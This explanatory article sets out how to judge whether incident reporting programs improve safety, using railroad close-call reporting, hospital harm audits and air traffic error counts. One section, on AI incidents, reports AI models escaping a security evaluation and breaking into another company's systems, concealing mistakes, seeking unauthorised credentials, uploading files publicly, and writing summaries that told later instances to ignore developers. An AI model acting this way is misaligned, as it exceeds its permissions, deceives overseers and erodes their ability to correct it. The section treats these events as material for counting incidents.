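# How to tell whether an incident reporting program improved safety

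## What does it mean for a reporting program to make things safer?

An incident reporting program collects reports of incidents and near misses from people or organisations so that someone can find the causes and fix them. A near miss, which railroads call a close call, is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Reporting may be voluntary or mandatory, and reports may be confidential or public. American pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, and the system has received more than 2 million reports. Hospitals and the nuclear, chemical and railroad industries also have reporting programs.

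Organisations that run an incident reporting program often credit it with the safety gains that follow. This is hard to check, because an accident that the program prevented leaves no record. The same difficulty now arises in artificial intelligence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries to advise on reporting systems for the United States. Anyone who copies those industries' programs has reason to ask whether they made people safer and, if so, which parts were responsible.

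### From a close call to a fix

Suppose a train runs through a switch that is set the wrong way and damages the switch, but the train stays on the rails and nobody gets hurt. A crew that fears punishment may not report the damage, and another train could later derail there. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) describes a railroad site where such unreported damage had led to many derailments.

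A reporting program is supposed to improve safety in several steps. Somebody notices an event and reports it, somebody else works out why it happened, and the organisation takes a corrective action, such as adding a rule, putting up a sign or redesigning a part. That action should make similar events rarer.

On US railroads the chain takes the form of the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, or C3RS. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, began it as a pilot in 2007. An audit for Congress, GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), describes the steps:

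1. An employee sends NASA a written account of the event, usually within three working days.
2. NASA staff check that the event qualifies, phone the employee if the account is unclear, remove names and other identifying details, and destroy the original.
3. A peer review team at the railroad, whose members are managers, union representatives and an FRA inspector, studies the anonymous version to find the root cause and recommends corrective actions.
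4. Railroad management decides which recommendations to adopt, and carries them out as its resources allow.

NASA can act as the third party because it neither regulates railroads nor employs their crews. This independence matters more for railroads than for most industries. Under a federal law of 1908, an injured railroad worker gets compensation only by proving that the railroad was negligent, and the amount depends on each side's share of the blame. Ranney and colleagues point out that this gives each side a financial reason to blame the other, which makes it hard to talk frankly about what went wrong.

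Employees who report also get protection from discipline. A new rule, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors* (2026), wrote part of this protection into regulation. A railroad may not suspend or revoke an engineer's or conductor's certificate over a rule violation that the employee reported to C3RS if both NASA and the peer review team accepted the report. The protection does not cover wilful violations, or events that injured someone, released hazardous material or caused damage above the FRA's threshold for reportable accidents ($11,300 in 2022).

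Because of these exclusions, C3RS never receives reports of the serious accidents that people most want to prevent. C3RS can reduce those accidents only if minor events have the same causes. Ranney and colleagues assumed this when they counted derailments both above and below the threshold, reasoning that a fix for one kind could prevent the other.

The chain can fail at any step. *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) found weak points at most of them. Peer review teams complained that reports often lacked the detail they needed. When NASA phoned employees for more, only about 50 to 60 percent responded. Reports took 30 to 90 days to reach the teams, partly because a deliberate delay helps hide who wrote them. Only one railroad in the evaluation formally tracked its corrective actions and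 their results.

A program can also change safety without going through the chain. Employees may become more alert because people around them talk about close calls. Immunity may also make them careless, so Ranney and colleagues checked the injury and incident data for increases. A program's effect is the net result of all these changes, wanted and unwanted.

### The effect is a difference from what would have happened

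"Effect" has a narrow meaning in evaluation. It is the difference between the outcome with the program and the outcome that the same place would have had, over the same period, without it:

effect = (outcome with the program) − (outcome without the program)

The last term is the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the program. Nobody can observe it at a site that has the program, so every evaluation has to estimate it, for example from the site's own past or the record of a site without the program. A before-and-after comparison assumes that nothing would have changed otherwise.

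According to CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment*, an FRA analysis found that accidents per million train miles fell by about 20 percent at railroads participating in C3RS and by 3 percent at the others. The article also says the program reduced accidents by approximately 20 percent, which attributes the whole fall to the program. If we make the large assumption that the participants' rate would otherwise have fallen by 3 percent too, the program reduced it by about 17.5 percent, from 97 percent of its starting level to 80 percent.

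Vince Verna, vice president of the locomotive engineers' union BLET, has quoted a different FRA figure, a 26.5 percent improvement that came at a "5% faster rate" than it otherwise would have. This could mean that accident rates would have fallen by 21.5 percent anyway, in which case C3RS left them about 6 percent lower than they would have been. It could also mean that C3RS made the improvement one-twentieth larger, in which case it left accident rates less than 2 percent lower. On either reading, most of the improvement would have happened without the program.

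The phrase "without the program" also needs a careful definition. Several railroads told GAO that they had stayed out of C3RS because they already ran similar reporting systems, and federal rules now require the largest freight railroads to have an internal one. For such a railroad, "without the program" means continuing with its own system, so C3RS could be a good program and still have a small effect.

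A confounder is something other than the program that changes the outcome and could be mistaken for the program's effect. Railroads choose whether to join C3RS, and managers who care enough about safety to join may well have been improving it already. The participants are also an unusual group. Of the 23 that GAO counted in August 2022, nine were passenger railroads and none was among the seven largest freight railroads. By August 2026, the Federal Railroad Administration's (FRA) *Participating Railroads* list included only one of those seven, Norfolk Southern, as a pilot. Multer and colleagues found lower accident rates at participating railroads "in some cases" in the FRA's data, but the pattern was not consistent over time, and they could not rule out confounders such as other safety measures.

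Confounders can hide a program's benefit as well as create the appearance of one. At one pilot site, the C3RS years included several very snowy winters, and staff told the evaluators that heavy snow causes extra derailments. In a simple before-and-after comparison, any extra derailments caused by snow would have counted against the program. Ranney and colleagues collected monthly snowfall figures and adjusted for them.

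### Counts, exposure and chance

The outcome is the measure of safety that a study compares, such as derailments or patient injuries. A raw count of it is rarely enough, because the count also depends on exposure: the amount of activity in which the events could occur. Dividing the count by the exposure gives a rate. Here is an invented rail yard, a year before and a year after it starts a reporting program:

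| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Derailments | 12 | 9 |
| Cars moved | 600,000 | 360,000 |
| Derailments per 100,000 cars moved | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Each car the yard moved was a quarter more likely to be involved in a derailment than before. Total derailments still fell by a quarter because the yard moved 40 percent fewer cars. A press release could accurately report that drop without mentioning the higher risk per car.

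Ranney and colleagues used the same measure, incidents per 100,000 cars moved, at a pilot site where the workload varied widely. At the other sites, the workload was steady from year to year, so they divided incidents by calendar time. The right exposure measure depends on the outcome. Cars moved suits derailments, because most derailments happen in yards, while hours worked suits employee injuries. Train miles, which the FRA uses in its comparisons, are less suitable because a railroad that switches to longer trains runs fewer train miles for the same number of cars. Its rate can then rise even if nothing changes in the yard.

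Chance is the other problem with small numbers. Suppose that derailments occur independently of one another and at a steady underlying rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. (Ranney and colleagues tested this on real derailments and found that the length of one gap between them told almost nothing about the next.) The yard's rate after the program is 2.5/2.0 = 1.25 times its rate before. The standard error of the logarithm of that ratio is approximately

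√(1/12 + 1/9) ≈ 0.44

and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.25 × e^(−1.96 × 0.44) to 1.25 × e^(1.96 × 0.44), or from about 0.53 to 3.0. A confidence interval is a range from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95 percent of repeated studies. So the yard's figures are compatible with a rate that nearly halved and with one that tripled. With ten times as many derailments and ten times the traffic, the interval would narrow to between 0.95 and 1.64, which still does not exclude "no change".

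A confidence interval of this kind accounts only for chance. If the second year was snowier, the interval will be just as narrow but centred on the wrong number.

### Offering a program, using it well, and its separate parts

"Does the program work?" can mean at least three things, and people who disagree about a program are sometimes answering different ones.

One question is whether offering the program helps. A regulator needs to know this before promoting the program across an industry, since some organisations will run it badly. Answering it requires comparing all the sites that got the program, including those where hardly anybody reported anything, with similar sites that did not.

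The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes three such sites, all terminals where a large freight railroad offered C3RS to engineers and conductors, at first for twelve months. The launch took place over two days in crew rooms, between jobs, and anyone who was off work missed it. The railroad had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year, and employees doubted that this one would protect them. Reporting varied from terminal to terminal, and peer review teams found that many reports had too little detail to analyse easily. Derailment figures from those terminals could show what effect offering C3RS had there, but very little about its effect once a workforce trusts it.

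Whether using a reporting program well improves safety is a separate question from whether offering it does. For example, a program might cut derailments by 20 percent where people use it properly and have no effect elsewhere. If half of the sites use it properly, and all the sites are equal in size and risk, then offering it cuts derailments by 10 percent overall. Ranney and colleagues were interested in the effect of proper use, which is 20 percent in this example. They warn that evaluators often confuse "implementation failure" with the failure of a program, and they assessed how well each pilot site was running C3RS before they looked for any effect on safety.

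It is reasonable to judge a program by the sites that use it well, but those sites tend to have committed managers, time for meetings and decent relations with the unions, all of which could reduce accidents without any program. The fair comparison is with sites that would have used the program equally well if offered it, and those are hard to identify. The number of reports is not a reliable measure of how well a site uses the program, either, since Ranney and colleagues concluded that detailed reports did more for corrective actions than numerous ones.

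The remaining question is whether a particular part of the program helps, such as the immunity, the analysis, or the feedback to the people who report. C3RS combines all three, so comparing it with no program tests only their combined effect. To test one part, a study needs two versions of the program that differ only in that part. Multer and colleagues suggest a modest trial of this kind. NASA would give some employees the existing form, where the narrative comes last and tired reporters skimp on it, and give others a form that begins with the narrative. The trial would measure how detailed the reports are, which is several steps removed from measuring accidents.

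The rail industry's dispute over C3RS is largely about its protection from discipline. According to CBS News, the big freight railroads worry that this protection lets "repeat offenders" take advantage, and they consider their own internal programs more effective. The unions believe it is the reason anyone reports at all. Proof that C3RS as a whole reduces accidents would not settle the dispute, because the same analysis with less immunity might have worked as well.

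Whichever of these questions a study asks, five things can mislead it:

- A secular trend, meaning a long-run rise or fall that does not depend on the program, may account for the change: in GAO's figures, US train accidents from human factors fell from 1,353 in 2004 to 656 in 2009, a year in which C3RS was running at only three railroads.
- Organisations often turn to reporting after a disaster, as the big freight railroads promised to do after the 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, and an unusually bad period tends to give way to a more ordinary one whatever anybody does, which is regression to the mean.
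- Other safety measures may arrive at the same time and do the work.
- Serious accidents may be so rare that even a large effect disappears among the chance variation.
- The program may alter the capture probability, the chance that people detect, report and classify an event that occurs, so that the count moves when safety has not.

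## Why do event counts change when a reporting program begins?

A reporting program is meant to record events that would otherwise go unrecorded, so a successful program changes the records that an evaluator would like to judge it by. Collecting more months of the same records does not help, because each month has the same distortion.

### How a count can double while safety improves

The number of recorded events is a product:

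recorded events = true events × capture probability

Suppose 100 events happen at a site in the year before a reporting program begins, and employees record one in five of them, or 20. Corrective actions then cut the yearly number of events to 80, but employees no longer fear punishment and now record half of them, or 40.

| | True events | Capture probability | Recorded events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
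| Year before | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Year after | 80 | 0.5 | 40 |

The site had a fifth fewer events and twice as many records.

The count can also fall while safety gets worse. At a second invented site, managers start disciplining people over the mistakes they report. True events rise from 100 to 120, but the probability that an event is reported falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the count drops from 50 to 30. Anyone who looked only at the count would think the site had become 40 percent safer.

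For the first site, dividing the second year by the first gives

2.0 (recorded) = 0.8 (true) × 2.5 (capture)

The evaluator sees only that the recorded count doubled, a ratio of 2.0. This could also happen if true events doubled and recording stayed the same, or if only recording changed. Knowing whether the share of events recorded rose or fell helps a little. If the count fell and that share almost certainly did not, then true events almost certainly fell by at least as much as the count. If the count and the share both rose, the count alone does not show whether safety improved or worsened.

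When people look harder for events in one period or group, they find more there, which epidemiologists call surveillance bias. An event is counted only if somebody notices it, somebody reports it and somebody decides that it meets the definition. If these steps have probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the probability that an event is counted, called the capture probability, is 0.2. A new sensor changes the first probability, immunity for people who report changes the second, and a new definition changes the third.

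### Better reporting raises the count

At the C3RS pilot site that Ranney and colleagues call Site 1, one category of incidents in the railroad's safety database consisted mainly of run-through switches. The railroad recorded an average of 0.3 of these incidents a month before C3RS and in its early years, and 2.8 a month in the later years. Interviewees said that C3RS had contributed to better tracking. If the true number stayed the same, the railroad had earlier been recording at most about one run-through in nine. That is believable, because interviewees at another pilot site said that crews used to try to fix damaged switches themselves without telling a manager.

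Here the higher count probably went with lower risk, since a railroad can repair a damaged switch only if it knows about it. The average monthly cost of human-factor incidents at Site 1 fell from $103,131 to $48,738 per 100,000 cars moved after tracking improved. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), and the evaluators had left out one month in which a single derailment did more than $2 million of damage. They called the result an intriguing possibility rather than a convincing case.

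Hospitals offer better measurements of capture probability, because auditors can read patients' charts and check whether the hospital recorded the harm they find. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services has done this twice for patients on Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers older people. The first report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that hospitals' reporting systems captured 14 percent of harm events from October 2008. The auditors later followed up 266 events from October 2018, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals had captured 94 (35 percent) and missed 49 percent, and the remaining 16 percent were unclear.

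Chart reviews in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* found that 27 percent of Medicare patients suffered harm in 2008 and 25 percent in 2018, so actual harm had hardly changed. If we use harmed patients as a stand-in for harm events and multiply these rates by the capture figures, hospitals' own records would have shown about 4 harmed patients per 100 in 2008 and at least 9 in 2018. A count built on those records could therefore have more than doubled while patients were about as safe as before. This calculation is rough, and part of the apparent gain in capture arises because the 2008 figure covers only incident reporting systems, while the later one includes other kinds of surveillance.

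Serious events can go unreported too, even though they are harder to overlook. In the American sample, hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary harm, according to Fierce Healthcare. Koike, Ito and colleagues (2022), in *Change in the Number of Patient Safety Reports*, analysed 96,332 reports that staff at a large Japanese hospital filed over 16 years. The number of near misses and harmless incidents reported per hospital worker rose first. Reports of moderate harm rose later, and reports at the two most severe levels showed no significant change. The researchers interpret this as a safety culture maturing, with staff first getting into the habit of reporting and then overcoming their fear of admitting harm. They may be right, but reports of moderate harm would also have risen if the hospital had been harming more patients, and the study had no independent count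 of harm.

### Immunity, blame and narrow definitions lower it

Some programs remove events from the record without preventing them. A railroad can revoke an engineer's certification for violations such as speeding or passing a stop signal, so the number of decertifications looks like a reasonable measure of safe driving. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Continued Improvements at One C3RS Site* (2015) presented a 31 percent fall in decertifications per worker hour as evidence that the program had improved safety. The fall was statistically significant, and a comparison site showed no significant change.

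Four years later, Ranney and colleagues rejected the measure. C3RS protected engineers from decertification for violations they reported, so reporting alone could lower the number of decertifications. Data from the comparison site could not reveal the error, because engineers there had no such protection. The 31 percent figure compares the first two years of C3RS with the next three, so immunity could have caused the fall only if engineers used it more over time. That is plausible, because the 2015 summary's survey found that workers had become more willing to report.

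The same objection applies to a result that Ranney and colleagues kept. Their summary of safety impacts includes a 39 percent fall in discipline hearings at Site 3, although people who report under C3RS are also protected from discipline. The railroad avoided an estimated $890,000 in costs, but the drop in hearings does not show that crews broke fewer rules.

Managers can also hide events to make their own unit look good. *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2013) reports that investigations in 2005 and 2008 found managers at the radar facility serving Dallas/Fort Worth had intentionally misclassified controllers' errors as pilots' errors or as "non-events". This lowered the facility's total.

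A narrow definition of harm can keep event counts low even when staff report honestly. Of the harm events from October 2018 that hospitals did not record, hospitals said 46 percent were missed because staff did not consider them harm, and another 18 percent because recording such events was not standard practice. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* recommends that federal agencies align the definitions of harm. If hospitals adopt a broader definition, their counts will rise.

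### Air traffic control changes its definitions and its detectors

On 1 October 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, adopted the international definition of a runway incursion, which covers any incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on the protected area of a runway. Until then, the FAA had counted an event as an incursion only if it involved a potential conflict with an aircraft, and had filed the rest as "surface incidents".

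The FAA recoded earlier years under the new definition to keep the series comparable. According to its *Annual Runway Safety Report 2009*, the recoded series shows incursions rising by 13 percent, from 892 in fiscal 2007 to 1,009 in fiscal 2008. Without recoding, the rise would have looked much larger. The FAA placed the former surface incidents in the lowest-risk category, which made up 59 percent of all incursions over four years. If that category held only former surface incidents, and its share was similar in 2007, the old definition would have given roughly 370 incursions that year, and the new total would have been nearly three times as high. The most serious incursions, which the redefinition was unlikely to affect, rose from 24 to 25.

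Even the 13 percent increase may not be real. The recoded figures are estimates, based only on events that somebody recorded at the time. The FAA had also launched a runway safety campaign in August 2007, which may have made people more willing to report.

A second jump came two years later, when the count of operational errors rose 53 percent, from 1,234 in fiscal 2009 to 1,887 in fiscal 2010. An operational error occurs when a controller lets aircraft get closer together than the rules allow. The FAA attributed most of the increase to better reporting. Controllers could now report their own errors to a non-punitive program, and the facilities that guide aircraft near airports had software that automatically detected when aircraft got too close.

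The inspector general was sceptical that the introduction of automated detection explained the rise in errors. The centres that guide high-altitude traffic had used automated detection for years, so its introduction elsewhere could not explain why their errors rose by 39 percent, from 353 to 489. The definition of an error also changed. The FAA's safety overseers revoked a waiver that had let aircraft landing side by side in Southern California fly closer together than normal, then reclassified 147 landings made under it as errors.

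Outside the high-altitude centres, errors rose from 881 to 1,398. Without the 147 reclassified landings, they rose to 1,251, an increase of 42 percent, which is only slightly more than the 39 percent increase at the centres. So the new software seems to explain little of the increase. But the centres may also have begun recording a larger share of their errors. The inspector general mentions better tools for replaying incidents and a stricter approach to controllers who fail to catch a pilot's mistake in repeating an instruction, and both could have increased the number of errors recorded at any facility.

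In fiscal 2011 the count barely changed from the year before, at 1,895. It would have risen about 9 percent if the FAA had not reclassified 157 events at Charlotte's airport as non-events. All of them involved one disabled airliner that was partly inside a runway's protected area while controllers cleared 157 take-offs and landings there. One could reasonably count that as one event or as 157.

Even automated detection does not capture every event. FAA staff investigated an alert from the new software only if the aircraft had kept less than 70 percent of the required separation. Changing that cut-off would change the count even if the traffic stayed the same.

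### AI incidents and software flaws

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a security evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of its own, in which its models had, among other things, concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they were not authorised to use and uploaded files to the public internet (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*).

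The earliest of the six dated from October 2025. A chart of disclosures by month would therefore show a burst in September 2026, even though some of the behaviour was nearly a year old. Plotting incidents by the date they happened would be better, but it would still make 2025 look safer than it was, because people were not searching as hard then and may never find some of that year's incidents.

Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that there were two causes. OpenAI had lacked sufficient controls to catch such incidents, and its models had become capable faster than it expected. The first affects how many incidents are caught and the second how many happen, and we can't tell from six disclosures how much each contributed. OpenAI has since introduced a procedure that lets any employee flag a suspected case, and it plans to publish the clear-cut ones within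 six business days. If the procedure works, disclosures will increase again.

There is also no agreed unit for counting incidents. In one of the six incidents, a model wrote summaries of its own earlier work that included instructions to ignore developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries and disclosed them as a single incident. Matias and Zhang point out that there are no standards for AI incidents, so another developer could count the same behaviour differently.

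Counts of software flaws pose the same problem. In a hypothetical public register, the number of new security flaws listed rises from 10,000 one year to 20,000 the next, after AI tools have made flaws easier to find. Attackers are known to exploit 2 percent of the listed flaws in both years, so the number of flaws known to be exploited also doubles, from 200 to 400.

The number of recorded software flaws can double without software becoming twice as dangerous, because the total counts only flaws that people have found, and a flaw can exist for years before anybody records it. However, the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploited stayed at 2 percent. This is evidence against the most reassuring explanation, that AI was mainly finding obscure flaws no attacker wanted, because the exploited share should then have fallen.

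But the number of exploited flaws also depends on the chance that each one is recorded, since somebody has to catch an attack and trace it to a flaw on the list. Attackers may have been using some of these flaws before anyone listed them, in which case the new records describe attacks that were already happening. Attackers may also now be using AI to find and exploit more flaws, which would be a real increase in danger. To tell these apart, researchers would need a measure that stays consistent from year to year, such as the number of attacks on the same set of monitored machines.

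### Independent records and audits

The simplest remedy is to choose an outcome that people record in the same way whether or not the program exists. Examples are derailments that do enough damage to require a report under federal rules, and deaths. Near misses rarely leave a record independent of the program. Official records also need checking, because their reporting rules can change. The damage threshold for a reportable railroad accident rose from $9,200 in 2010 to $11,300 in 2022.

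Where no such outcome exists, an evaluator can measure capture directly with a random audit. Auditors look for events in a sample of all activity, whether or not anyone reported a problem, and check how many the program recorded. The HHS reviewers found 299 harm events in a random sample of 770 patients from October 2018, and the follow-up covered 266 of those events. The 35 percent capture figure has a sampling uncertainty of about 6 percentage points either way. The unclear cases add more uncertainty, because the figure would be 51 percent if hospitals had captured all of them.

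Random audits work in hospitals because harm there is common. If an event happens once in 100,000 train trips, an audit of 1,000 trips will almost certainly find nothing. Audits can also deter misreporting. Quality Digest reported that the FAA's safety overseers began unannounced on-site audits at Dallas/Fort Worth after the misclassification there. Because those audits targeted a facility already under suspicion, they can't be used to estimate what share of events other facilities report.

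In medicine, auditors usually find adverse events by reviewing records with a trigger tool. Nurses or pharmacists search a patient's chart for triggers, such as an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote. When they find one, they check whether the patient was harmed, and a physician confirms the finding. In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) compared this method with others on 795 patients at three American hospitals known for their safety programs. Of 393 adverse events, the trigger tool found 354, an automated search of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found 4. Because the voluntary systems had a capture probability near 1 percent, a few extra reports could double a hospital's count.

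Chart reviewers can also introduce surveillance bias. If they become stricter or more skilled during a study and read the charts in date order, their counts will show a trend that never happened. *Temporal trends in rates of patient harm resulting from medical care* (Landrigan et al., 2010) used random ordering to prevent this. Reviewers read 100 admissions per quarter from 2002 to 2007 at ten North Carolina hospitals, in random order, so that any drift in their judgement would affect all years equally. One team of reviewers came from inside the hospitals and another from outside. The rate of harm was high and did not change over the period, despite the state's efforts to improve patient safety.

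Blinding hides from reviewers whether a record comes from before or after the program began, or from a site that has the program. This is hard to do well because dates, drug names and form layouts can reveal the period. Reviewers also can't find events that staff never wrote down, so a program that teaches nurses to document mishaps more fully may raise the trigger tool's count along with the number of reports. Figures from different studies are not interchangeable. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*, a systematic review, found that published adverse event rates ranged from 7 to 40 percent.

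Definitions are easier to control. An evaluator can keep counting events by the rules in force when the study began, even if the organisation adopts new ones. If the rules have already changed, coders can classify every event under both the old and new rules for some months (double coding). If 200 events qualify under the new rules and 120 of those also qualify under the old, multiplying later counts by 0.6 puts them roughly on the old scale, as long as the mix of events stays similar. An evaluator can also recode past events under the new rules, as the FAA did, but this requires records of events that did not count at the time. The FAA had them only because it had tracked surface incidents separately.

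### Estimating the events that nobody recorded

Comparing two incomplete lists of events makes it possible to estimate how many events are missing from both. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark a batch of fish, release them, and check what fraction of the fish in a second catch are marked.

For incidents, suppose that a reporting program lists 40 events and a separate search of maintenance records turns up 30, of which 15 are on both lists. The program caught 15 of the 30 events in the maintenance records, so its capture probability is about one half, and the estimated total is

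N = (40 × 30) / 15 = 80

This is the second year of the invented site in the table above, where the program recorded 40 of 80 true events.

The estimate is valid only if the two lists are independent, meaning that being on one makes an event neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Conspicuous events, such as a badly damaged switch, tend to get into both records. If that raised the overlap from 15 to 20, the estimate would fall to 60, which is too low. An employee who has told C3RS about a mistake, however, may see no reason to tell a manager as well. If that cut the overlap from 15 to 10, the estimate would rise to 120, which is too high.

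Someone must also match events across the lists, which is difficult with C3RS because its reports are deliberately anonymous. Sometimes the lists don't overlap. In Classen and colleagues' study, the 354, 35 and 4 events add up to exactly the total of 393, so the published figures show no overlap between methods, and the formula would divide by zero.

If the lists depended on each other equally before and after a program began, both totals would be wrong by the same proportion, so the percentage change between them would still be correct. A new reporting program makes equal dependence unlikely because it gives employees a different place to report.

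## Would safety have improved without the program?

Even when a fall in accidents isn't due to a change in recording, the program may not have caused it. Accidents may have been falling for years, another safety measure may have started at the same time, or the organisation may have launched the program after an unusually bad year.

### When the outcome was already falling

Suppose a railroad has 100 derailments in one year, and steady improvements to its track cut the number by 5 percent every year after that. After five years, it starts a reporting program that has no effect.

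| | Derailments in each year | Yearly average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five years before | 100, 95, 90, 86, 81 | 90.5 |
| Five years after | 77, 74, 70, 66, 63 | 70.0 |

The average falls by 23 percent. Each year in the second row comes five years after the matching year in the first, so the ratio of the two averages is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. For a yearly fall of g and periods of n years,

ratio of averages = (1 − g)ⁿ

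Comparing single years would show an apparent fall of 5 percent, and comparing ten-year periods would show one of 40 percent. Evaluators like long periods because they reduce the influence of chance, but they also make this error larger.

A significance test does not detect this error, because it accounts only for chance. The railroad had about 452 derailments in the first period and 350 in the second. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.67 to 0.89, which excludes 1, the value for no change, even though the program did nothing.

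A worsening trend can hide a benefit. If growing traffic pushed derailments up by 5 percent a year and the program cut them by 20 percent, the second average would be 1.05⁵ × 0.8 = 1.02 times the first, and the program would look useless. A trend can also reverse the apparent direction of an effect. *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* describes a trial in which the outcome was improving at sites that did not yet have the intervention. The intervention seemed slightly helpful before the analysts adjusted for this trend and slightly harmful afterward, although the confidence interval still included a benefit.

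One remedy is to project the earlier trend forward and compare later years with the projection. But the trend may change at about the time the program starts, because the problems that led the organisation to start it probably worried other people too. This seems to have happened in English hospitals in the 2000s.

### The Safer Patients Initiative

The Health Foundation, a British charity, ran the Safer Patients Initiative in National Health Service (NHS) hospitals. It was broader than a reporting program. Staff reviewed deaths, measured rates of adverse events, held safety briefings and told visiting managers about their concerns. They also adopted specific practices, such as better hand hygiene and closer monitoring of patients who might get worse. Independent researchers compared these hospitals with others that did not take part.

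The first phase began in January 2005 in four hospitals, one in each UK country, and the charity invested £775,000 in each hospital. Benning, Ghaleb and colleagues (2011), in *Large scale organisational intervention to improve patient safety in four UK hospitals*, compared these hospitals with 18 control hospitals in England. They read the case notes of patients over 65 with acute respiratory disease and checked, among other things, how often staff had recorded breathing rate between six and twelve hours after admission.

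The share of patients with a recorded rate rose from 37 to 78 percent in the program hospitals and from 40 to 69 percent in the control hospitals. Subtracting the controls' gain of 29 percentage points from the program hospitals' gain of 41 leaves about 12 that can be attributed to the Initiative. All 41 would have been attributed to it in a before-and-after study. Recording the rate was the only clinical process on which the program hospitals improved significantly more than the controls. The control hospitals improved more in their use of a formal severity score for pneumonia (from 2 to 23 percent, against 2 to 9 percent in the program hospitals), though that difference could easily have been chance.

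The second phase ran from March 2007 to September 2008 in nine English hospitals, which Benning, Dixon-Woods and colleagues (2011), in *Multiple component patient safety intervention in English hospitals*, compared with nine matched controls. Among the outcomes were two infections that patients often catch in hospital: *Clostridium difficile*, which attacks the gut, and MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics. Benning (2011), in *Evaluating Interventions to Make Healthcare Safer*, a doctoral thesis on the same evaluation, gives the median rates:

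| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *C. difficile* per 1,000 bed days, program hospitals | 1.37 | 0.66 | −52% |
| *C. difficile* per 1,000 bed days, control hospitals | 1.26 | 0.77 | −39% |
| MRSA per 100,000 bed days, program hospitals | 17.8 | 6.8 | −62% |
| MRSA per 100,000 bed days, control hospitals | 17.4 | 4.3 | −75% |

Without the control hospitals, the Initiative would seem to have halved one infection and cut the other by more than 60 percent. Compared with the control hospitals, those in the Initiative did better on *C. difficile* and worse on MRSA, but neither difference was close to statistically significant (p = 0.65 and p = 0.69). The "before" period for MRSA was also six years long, so any existing trend had plenty of time to affect the before-and-after comparison.

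One result did favour the Initiative. Among the medical patients whose notes the researchers read, the death rate fell from 10.3 to 6.1 percent in program hospitals and rose from 17.3 to 21.4 percent in control hospitals (p = 0.043). Benning warns against giving this result much weight. The evaluators had set their significance threshold at 0.01 because they were running many tests, and some would produce p-values below 0.05 by chance. Reviewers also judged fewer than 8 percent of the deaths avoidable, so better care could hardly have produced such a large gap.

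Benning and colleagues remark that they could have reached a different conclusion without a control group measured over the same period. Most studies of this kind lack one. Of the 245 recent evaluations of patient safety interventions reviewed in the thesis, 175 (71 percent) had none.

### Why the control hospitals improved

Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015), in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*, call this pattern a "rising tide". Public concern about a problem, such as hospital infections, leads people to design and evaluate new programs. The same concern leads hospitals everywhere to make their own changes. When the evaluation compares program hospitals with controls, both groups have improved and the difference between them is small.

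This explanation could be used to excuse any program whose hospitals improve no more than the controls, so the researchers list what evidence would support it. The strongest is data from outside the study showing that the whole health system improved. The next strongest is evidence that both groups had begun to improve before the program started. Interviews in which staff at both program and control hospitals describe outside pressure to improve are weaker evidence, and press articles and government reports showing widespread concern are the weakest.

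Evidence from the Safer Patients Initiative suggests that safety might have improved without the program. Over four years that overlapped with its second phase, MRSA bloodstream infections across England and Wales fell from 1.88 to 0.91 per 10,000 bed days and *C. difficile* infections fell from 16.75 to 9.49, according to Medical Xpress (2012). Monitoring of patients was also improving in both the participating and comparison hospitals before the second phase began.

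A different explanation is contamination, in which control sites learn about the program from participating sites and copy it. A general trend, by contrast, would improve safety at all hospitals, including those with no connection to the study. Contamination is unlikely in the second phase because the evaluators recruited the control hospitals and collected their data afterwards, so staff there could not have known at the time that theirs was a control hospital.

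In the MERIT trial, researchers randomly assigned Australian hospitals to introduce emergency teams for deteriorating patients or to continue without them. They counted unexpected deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned admissions to intensive care. An earlier study had led them to expect 26 of these events per 1,000 admissions, but the rate was only about 7 in each group before the teams started work. It then fell by 0.39 per 1,000 in hospitals with the teams and by 1.41 in those without. Random assignment made the comparison fair, but the low starting rate left the teams little room to reduce it.

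Chen and colleagues also suspect a rising tide, meaning improvement that would have happened without the program, in two studies of an American program in which hospitals report their surgical results and compare them with other hospitals' results. Death rates fell at both participating and non-participating hospitals. They suspect the same of Matching Michigan, an English program to reduce infections that was introduced in stages. The surgical program is closer to incident reporting than the Safer Patients Initiative was, since it relies mainly on information about what went wrong.

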